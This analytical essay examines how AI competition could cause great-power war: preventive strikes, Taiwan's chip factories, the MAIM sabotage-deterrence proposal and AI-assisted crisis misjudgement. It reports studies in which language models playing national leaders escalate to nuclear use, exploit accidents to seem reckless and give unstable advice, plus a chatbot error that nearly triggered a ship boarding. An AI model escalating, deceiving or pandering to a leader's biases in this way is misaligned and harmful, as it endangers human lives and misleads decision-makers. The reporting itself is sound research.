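Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. This fits the inequality, because once a state has AGI, its leaders no longer doubt that it is possible, and they may have better cyberweapons to stop others from getting it. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attacking China today would be far more dangerous because China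 could retaliate with them.

### What leaders believe

Leaders can only estimate each term in the inequality, which is why Mueller thinks beliefs matter more than AI's real abilities. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, was a preventive war against weapons that did not exist. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses research by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that such mistakes are a particular danger when a state could be arming in secret, because a rival has to decide on suspicion alone.

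Better information does not always make war less likely, though. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it became surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Similarly, genuine evidence that a rival's AI was improving itself very fast could turn a vague worry into a decision to attack. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely in that case.

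Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that keeping officials ignorant of what AI may soon do would be reckless, but that convincing them it will decide the balance of power could make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army. He admits that companies influence such beliefs more than governments do, and that companies need to excite investors. Political leaders are not following his advice either, and President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

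Leaders' doubts about AI are therefore a weaker safeguard than they were a few years ago, especially now that AI is visibly speeding up AI research. The other two safeguards, poor odds of success and the risk of nuclear war, should hold even for a government that takes superintelligence seriously, provided it still believes its rival could retaliate.

The risk of such a war by 2040 can be roughly estimated by multiplying four guesses. There is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that a great power's leaders will become convinced that a nuclear-armed rival is about to gain lasting dominance through AI. If they do, there is perhaps a 25 per cent chance that they will think a strike could stop it, then a 20 per cent chance that they will order one despite the nuclear risk, and a 50 per cent chance that the strike will lead to sustained fighting. The product is about 0.5 per cent. If clear evidence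 of runaway progress made the first step certain, the estimate would rise to 2.5 per cent.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Fear of falling behind could be more dangerous over Taiwan. China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

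The factories matter partly because they are a source of power as well as wealth. Powell's third kind of commitment problem concerns such prizes, such as the Golan Heights, which gave whoever held them a military advantage. A state may refuse to give one up because its rival would use the added strength to demand more. In one version of his model, this causes a war only if the prize raises its owner's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the total value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the chance has to rise by at least 0.25. If war destroys half, the prize has to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

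War would probably destroy Taiwan's chip factories. Even if China captured them intact, it would struggle to run them, because they need Dutch machines, foreign chemicals and thousands of skilled engineers. Some Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because attacking the island would cut off chips that China's economy needs.

American export controls weaken the deterrent effect of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips. If China can't buy the best chips anyway, it has less to lose from their disappearance. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States gets 80 units of advanced chips a year from Taiwan and 20 from elsewhere, while China gets 20 from its own factories. Destroying Taiwan's factories would leave each country with 20 units a year, erasing a five-to-one American advantage in new chips. The overall American advantage would not disappear immediately, because American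 companies would keep the chips already in their data centres, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, now also makes advanced chips in Arizona. But a Chinese leader who feared permanent inferiority could see a benefit in a war that destroyed the factories.

Blockading Taiwan would also be a less frightening first step than attacking a rival's homeland. It would not kill anyone in Virginia or Shanghai, so leaders might think they could control what followed. Even a war that began for other reasons could spread to the AI industry. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either great power might attack the other's AI industry to pressure or weaken it.

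China's claim to Taiwan long predates the AI industry, and a decision to invade would depend at least as much on Chinese politics, Taiwan's own choices and the chance of American intervention as on AI. AI would mostly affect the timing, by making leaders think they had to act before the other side became too strong. If the chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan by 2040 would otherwise be 10 per cent, and competition over AI makes it a fifth more likely, AI adds two percentage points. That is four times the estimate for a direct attack on a rival's AI, although both figures are guesses.

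## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that fears a rival's AI could threaten to sabotage it, hoping that the threat alone will keep the rival from racing ahead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a deterrence regime based on this threat. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War name for mutual vulnerability.

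### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, mainly by inventing new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, and they could do so because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres, which are hard to hide. A state that expected sabotage would not try to seize dominance.

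David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. It rises from ordinary spying to covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a new model, then to open cyberattacks, missile or drone strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down. Delaney extends the list to killing leading researchers and to nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the country. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the more extreme methods.

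Several measures are meant to keep the regime stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of project they would attack and let each other check what their data centres were doing. They would build the largest data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would leave them exposed rather than bury or fortify them. The superpowers made a similar bargain in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

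### A prediction or a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM describes what states will do or what they should do. Delaney later concluded that it does both. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become the default, but also urges the United States to threaten any rival project that aims for superintelligence and to expand its ability to launch cyberattacks. One stated purpose is to "maintain strategic advantage", which fits badly with a threat that is supposed to be mutual.

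If sabotage is coming anyway, governments can only try to make it less dangerous, but if they have a choice, they can also refuse to take part. Delaney estimated how likely the prediction is to come true if the United States is ahead. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about 25 per cent, which is high enough to take seriously but far too low to treat as the default outcome.

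The second figure seems too high to me. It covers only cases where China attacks and does enough damage to delay the United States by half a year. Even with Delaney's numbers, the most likely outcome is that one of the three steps fails, and in some of those cases China attacks and the United States fights back.

### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | A society | An AI project |
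| When a state carries it out | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival succeeds |
| What sets it off | Missiles in flight, which radar and satellites can detect | Progress in research, much of it secret |
| How long the damage lasts | Generations | Probably months or a few years |

Sabotage does less damage than a nuclear strike, which makes the threat easier to believe in one respect. A leader might save his country from domination by disabling a rival's data centre, whereas he gains nothing by retaliating once his cities are in ruins. But the rival also has less to fear. Writing for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well risk continuing (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*).

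If, for example, dominance is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 5, the state gains on average by trying unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. If its rivals also offer it a share in AI's benefits worth 40 for holding back, a 55 per cent chance is enough, so sabotage deters much better when combined with a good offer.

In Tan's model, an AGI race has no credible second strike, so a state that waits has no protection. MAIM would supply a threat of sabotage earlier, during the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, because the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to profit from striking first.

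Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD work differently. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable system. They also think that because MAD succeeded even though its own assumptions were strained, failing to match it is a poor reason to reject MAIM. This is a reasonable reply to critics who demand an exact match, but it means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence for MAIM. The Iranian example doesn't help much either, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

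### Seeing how close a rival is

Governments have two main ways to watch a rival's AI without its consent. Satellites can show a data centre's size, cooling equipment and power supply, from which analysts can estimate how many chips it holds. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site that draws 1 gigawatt can run at most about 670,000 chips. To learn what the chips are doing, a government needs hackers or people inside the company.

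In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that monitoring chips, computing power and data centres, which outsiders can see best, is not enough, because progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of using data. A company that learns to train the same model with a third of the computing power can use a site a third as large. This is partly why DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even its developers' measurements are imprecise.

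Arnold also points out that AI development is spread among many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States working on the most advanced models. He thinks China can see more of American AI work than the United States can see of China's, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and Chinese firms operate in a closed society that is harder to infiltrate. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps outsiders follow their work, but a state that feared sabotage could keep its best models secret and spread false reports of slow progress.

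Spying can itself cause a crisis. An agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't tell whether the agent is there to monitor its progress or steal its technology. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM describes stealing a model as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

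Poor information can lead a government to miss a real bid for dominance or to attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and assumes China is racing to superintelligence, when it is only building a national cloud-computing service. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance in any given year, and that intelligence agencies notice 90 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Only about 27 per cent of their alarms would then be genuine. Even if the rival never made a bid, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40 per cent.

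Uncertainty should make leaders more reluctant to attack. In the earlier example of a strike with a 30 per cent chance of success, falling behind had to be at least a sixth as bad as nuclear war to justify the attack. If there is only a 27 per cent chance that the project is a bid for dominance, falling behind has to be about three-fifths as bad. But Arnold fears that each side may expect the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first.

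Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to let each other see more. They are right that spies would watch and hackers would prepare even without MAIM. But a government without a declared policy of sabotage can respond to an alarm by investigating further, while one that has promised to act makes its next threat less believable if it hesitates.

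### How much damage sabotage can do

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival, which could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis expects that developers, who track a model's performance closely, would notice interference with training and go back to the last good copy. He also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In the war games Abecassis knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's AI, which slows both programmes but never stops them.

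The 2026 war with Iran provides the first real evidence about physical attacks. The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf with swarms of drones. More than six months later, Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the strikes as part of Iran's strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain.

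The damage to the buildings was therefore large and lasting, but Amazon as a whole suffered less because it could tell customers to move their data to other regions. A MAIM attack would have to disable most of a rival's best computing power, not two sites out of many, and do it inside the rival's own territory. Iran was also already at war with the United States, so it had less reason than China would have to worry about starting one.

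Even a delay might be enough. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap is similar when AI starts to improve itself, a six-month setback would erase the American lead. But the saboteur might have to attack again after each recovery, and its own programme would suffer if the victim sabotaged it in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is easy to disrupt and will stay so for some time. The largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most AI companies is weak, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take money and time that a developer would rather spend on research. They also say it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the attacker, because a high risk of sabotage from any source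 discourages a project.

However, they also want early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far. For that, the rival has to know who attacked and why. If it mistakes a sabotaged training run for an ordinary fault, it will try again. Secret sabotage can slow a project without much risk of war, but it can hardly serve as a warning too.

Mutual vulnerability may also disappear because companies and governments have other reasons to protect their AI. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening and use hacking instead of missiles. But the same weaknesses would help criminals, terrorists and other hostile states. Since the Gulf attacks, data centre owners also have to consider countries like Iran, which would not be party to any American–Chinese understanding. Defences against Iranian drones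 may work against Chinese ones too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals models or attacks AI infrastructure, which would deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

### Where to draw the line

To avoid provoking an attack, a state must know what would trigger one. Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

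Abecassis thinks this line is too late and too blurred. By the time a rival crossed it, superintelligence might be only days or weeks away. A rival could also approach it in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. AI is already speeding up AI research. If it makes research twice as fast this year, three times as fast next year and ten times as fast the year after, no single month stands out as the moment to attack. The abilities that matter are also hard to separate from useful ones, because a model that writes better software for banks can usually write better software for AI research.

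Abecassis also thinks the plan is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know which projects to threaten. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor but would delay many of AI's benefits.

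Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to react. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly notes that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, yet it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire.

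Both examples involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile, whereas training an AI model is a normal business activity. MAIM would also often require a rival to stop something it is already doing. Schelling called this compellence and thought it was usually harder than deterrence, because the rival has to give in visibly. Sechser and Fuhrmann similarly found that nuclear weapons help more with deterring attacks than with extracting concessions.

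Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn how much is at stake, and they point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But most people changed their minds about atomic weapons only after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If governments recognize the stakes of superintelligence only after someone has built it, MAIM will have come too late.

### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

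Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that conventional strikes could do enough damage. They also warn that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the strike, so its rival would feel pressure to strike early. Because neither state could be sure when the dangerous moment had arrived, the three fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost paranoically.

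Even a cyberattack could be very dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Missile strikes would be worse, because most of the Chinese missiles that can reach Virginia, where many American data centres are, carry nuclear warheads, and American radar could not tell whether an approaching warhead was nuclear. China's leaders might prefer the danger of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States might also doubt their threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing.

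After an attack, American leaders would find it hard to negotiate without seeming to give in to blackmail. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to settle if China also agreed to slow its own AI. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, a peaceful settlement would be much less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act and sabotage is self-defence. That might justify an attack, but it does not make the attack safer, because the victim would probably see its own project as defensive. They also say that a rival that hardens its data centres and refuses to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". It is hard to see what those steps would be except much larger attacks.

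Proponents of sabotage threats concede that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. This is a serious gap in the proposal. Russia has little advanced AI to lose, so other states could not deter it by threatening its data centres. They would have to rely on their ordinary military and nuclear forces, as they do now.

### Resilience instead of vulnerability

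In early 2026 Mazarr answered Hendrycks and Khoja with an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States would gather better intelligence, keep pace in AI development, and make its AI industry and society harder to disrupt. Like Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, this is nearly the opposite of keeping AI vulnerable.

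Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will bring a sudden grab for dominance. He expects it to arrive in many steps, at different speeds in different fields, and thinks new drugs, weapons and factories will still take years to test and build. AI's abilities are still uneven, which supports his view, but its growing role in AI research makes a rapid jump easier to imagine.

Another problem with his plan is that he wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding, dispersing and hardening its own. If China does the same, each side will lose the information it most needs about the other. Still, resilience is safer in a crisis, because a state whose AI can survive an attack has less reason to attack first.

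### Would it prevent a great-power war?

MAIM has the best chance of preventing war if states never escalate far. Stuxnet damaged Iran's programme without starting a war, and hidden attacks on an AI project might give a frightened government an alternative to missiles. They could delay the project by months, which might be enough time for negotiations if both sides had already begun to talk.

Threatening the higher steps might raise the risk of war. The earlier estimate for a war by 2040 that begins with an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI was about 0.5 per cent. A declared MAIM regime might raise the chance that leaders fear a rival's bid for dominance from 20 to 40 per cent, because governments would be looking for one. It might also raise the chance that they think a strike could work from 25 to 40 per cent, because data centres would stay exposed. But it might lower the chance that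 a strike leads to sustained fighting from 50 to 30 per cent, because both sides would have discussed limits and moved data centres away from cities. If leaders are no more willing to order a strike than before, these changes together raise the risk of war to about 1 per cent.

So MAIM would have to prevent about half of the occasions on which leaders would otherwise fear a bid for dominance just to keep the risk of war from rising. Threats alone probably wouldn't achieve that, since a state that tries for dominance and fails loses little compared with what it could gain, and nobody knows exactly what would trigger sabotage. I think threats alone are more likely to give states a reason for war than to prevent one, although the added risk is small. The odds would be better if sabotage were the penalty for breaking an agreement that also shared AI's benefits, because each side would then know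 what was forbidden and have something to lose by doing it.

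## Whether AI would reduce or add to misjudgement in a crisis

Governments that misread each other can end up in a war that neither wanted. In the bargaining model, two rivals cannot find a deal if they disagree too much about who would win. If AI brought their estimates closer, it could prevent some wars without threatening anyone.

### The case for better information

Suppose two states, A and B, each estimate A's chance of winning a war. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal a fifth of the prize's value. About 17 per cent of the time, A's estimate will exceed B's by more than 0.2, which rules out a deal. If better forecasting halved the errors, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time.

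Shared estimates can prevent war even when they are wrong. If both states believe A would win with probability 0.9 when the true figure is 0.5, B will give up the whole prize rather than fight, which is unfair to B but peaceful. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the sameness that critics dislike in AI writing and art would help in a crisis, because rivals using similar simulations would expect similar results from a given move. However, if both sides' software overrated surprise attacks, as Europe's general staffs did in 1914, agreement would make war more likely.

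Kreps thinks a fast, visible race to AGI would be safer than a slow, secret one. She compares the present uncertainty to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She considers a single AGI run by the United Nations implausible. In her alternative, governments and companies would keep their own simulators but agree on how to test them, what assumptions to use and how to present the results.

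The history of those years is less encouraging than she suggests. By late 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and Washington announced that it knew it was far ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year partly to make up for this weakness, which he could no longer hide. Better information exposed his bluff, but it may also have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

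Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short, which Kreps should welcome, but rivals will have little time to agree on common simulators.

The best evidence that seeing more makes states safer comes from satellites. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be in military disputes with many casualties. But few states have such satellites, and most of those also have nuclear weapons, which may explain part of the difference.

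### Why rivals would hide more

A state that expects its rival to have better forecasts has more reason to mislead that rival. In 1995 an American ambassador showed Indian officials satellite pictures of preparations for a nuclear test, and India called the test off. India also learned from the pictures what to hide. Before the country's 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked mostly at night and kept track of when satellites would pass, and American intelligence missed the preparations.

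Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in a 2008 model that states may create uncertainty even if they start with the same facts. If a rival knew that a state was well armed, it would demand little, and the state could have saved its money by not arming. If the rival knew the state was unarmed, it would demand a lot. The state therefore does best by arming unpredictably, and its rival will sometimes guess wrong and start a war. AI can't remove this uncertainty by analysing more data, because the state creates it on purpose.

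AI also makes deception easier. Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine" applies to hiding a rival's plans as well as its missiles. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks, false radio traffic and double agents to convince Germany that they would land near Calais. AI could fabricate evidence of a far larger army, including soldiers' phone calls and family photographs. If a government relies on a forecasting model that its rival can download or copy, the rival can test deceptions on the model until one works, which it can't do in the same way with a human intelligence chief.

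Some leaders would fight even if they believed an accurate forecast. Suppose a president is sure to lose office if he accepts a humiliating settlement, but will keep it if he wins a war. A 20 per cent chance of victory may then look better to him than peace, however much the war harms his country. Better forecasts also don't make a rising state's promises more believable.

Better information should help most with governments' slow peacetime estimates of military strength, which an adviser can check against exercises, budgets and other countries' wars. It should help least in the first hours of a crisis, when each side is trying hardest to deceive the other.

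### Models as leaders

Another hope is that AI advisers would reduce misjudgement, because they don't get tired or frightened and can read every intelligence report. But Brundage warns that AI systems readily pander to human biases, so a president who is inclined to attack could get an adviser that agrees with him.

In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as leaders of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

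Those games had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Simulated and human players agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had a model act out a discussion among the players or just list its actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and telling a model about the players' backgrounds did not reproduce the way people's backgrounds affect their choices.

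In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

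In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that an accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks.

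The models predicted each other fairly well, except at the most important moments. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack on what turned out to be the last turn. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. Israel made the same mistake in October 1973, when it dismissed signs of a real attack because Egypt had mobilised its army so many times that year without attacking.

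Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that made Kennedy and Khrushchev look for a way out in 1962. If so, a calm adviser could be more dangerous than a frightened one. But his scenarios gave the models strong reasons to fight. Some included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and every game had a winner and a loser. People also escalate in games where nobody dies. Proud Prophet, a Pentagon war game that senior American officials played in 1983, ended in a huge nuclear exchange.

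### A test with real countries

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI ran a much larger test in August 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on building nuclear weapons, stopping their spread and arms control. The scenarios named a real country as the decision-maker. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

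Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, so a typical game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the pressure to win and from attacks provoking further attacks.

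The benchmark also showed that the models' advice is unstable. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For about a quarter of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and three officials each ask it once, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. An official who already wanted that answer could keep asking until the model gave it.

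The models' advice also varied widely by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and his colleagues point out that some of the difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. It may also reflect what people have written about North Korea. If a government used such a model to predict a rival's next move, the prediction could depend more on the rival's reputation than on the facts of the crisis. The language of the prompt may matter too. Jensen and his colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

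These experiments have serious limits. The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, and a model could not ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to 64 escalation trials, the models chose it 12 times. Neither Payne nor the benchmark tested the newest models of late 2026, and none of the four studies measured how AI advice changes what a human leader does. The results are a good reason not to let current models make the decision. They are much weaker evidence on whether a careful staff would do better or worse with a model's help, which researchers could test by giving AI to half the teams in a war game.

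### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

The best-documented case of AI advice misleading real officials comes from the war with Iran. CNN reported it on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, an intelligence report had warned the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to stop the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and military aircraft already in the air.

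The warning came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, so its readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

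Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they rechecked the intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The Pentagon and the Special Operations command in Hawaii that had supplied the information did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

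The story depends on four anonymous sources, and "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993, without any chatbot, American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. A boarding in 2026 would have been riskier because it would have been done by force during a war, but China would still have had strong reasons not to attack in response.

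AI changes how many such reports there are and how convincing they look. Suppose analysts write 200 alarming reports a year, 2 per cent of them are false, and senior staff have time to check 100. On average, two false reports will go unchecked. If AI lets the analysts write 2,000 reports with the same error rate and the staff can still check only 100, 38 false reports will go unchecked. Even if AI halved the error rate, 19 would go unchecked. CNN found that American military and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for checking what the systems produce. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to make the military an "AI-first" force.

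Kreps foresaw this kind of failure, accepting that a rare AI error could cause escalation if people trusted it and let it compound over several steps. She recommends that militaries test AI systems early and log their known faults, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. That would probably have helped here, since a rule requiring analysts to label AI-generated findings would have given officials a reason to check this one sooner.

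### Flash war

The officials who stopped the boarding had time to look again. Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before people understand what is happening. He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. A flash war could also begin if people approve whatever their software recommends. Brundage thinks hotlines may be too slow to stop one, and he knows of little public preparation for it.

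Speed alone does not cause escalation. Suppose two automated systems are exchanging attacks, one every three seconds, and each attack is 20 per cent stronger than the last. After 20 exchanges, or one minute, the attacks are about 38 times as strong. If each attack is 20 per cent weaker than the last instead, they fall to about 1 per cent of their original strength in the same time. But a system designed to match each attack could still escalate if it overestimated the damage by a fifth each time.

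Accidents make misjudgement more likely because the other side can't tell that they are accidents. They occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, and some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless. A government that attacked by mistake would probably try to explain, but the explanation would help only if the other side received and believed it before responding.

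Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and after the flash crash they cancelled many of the strangest trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Ships and armies move slowly, so a flash war is most likely where machines already have to react within seconds, such as in cyberspace, missile defence and fights between drone swarms. If leaders had to approve any attack on the rival's territory, the damage would stay limited even there, and a full great-power war seems unlikely to start this way. A short clash that forces leaders into a crisis, with dead soldiers on both sides and no clear account of who began it, seems much more plausible.

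### Who decides to launch

A mistake at machine speed would be worst if it involved nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. By August 2026, according to Jensen and his colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan had all said something similar. The other two nuclear-armed states, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, had not.

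These statements are political promises that no outsider can check, and a state may have a reason to break them. A threat to launch automatically can be more believable than one a leader must carry out, because the leader might lose their nerve or be talked out of it. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible. North Korea's leader might find automatic launch attractive because he has good reason to fear a strike that kills him before he can give an order.

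The promises also leave open how much AI may shape the information a human decision-maker sees. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship were human too. A president could have ten minutes to decide whether to fire before enemy warheads land. He would keep the promise by giving the order himself, even if everything he knew about the attack came from software.

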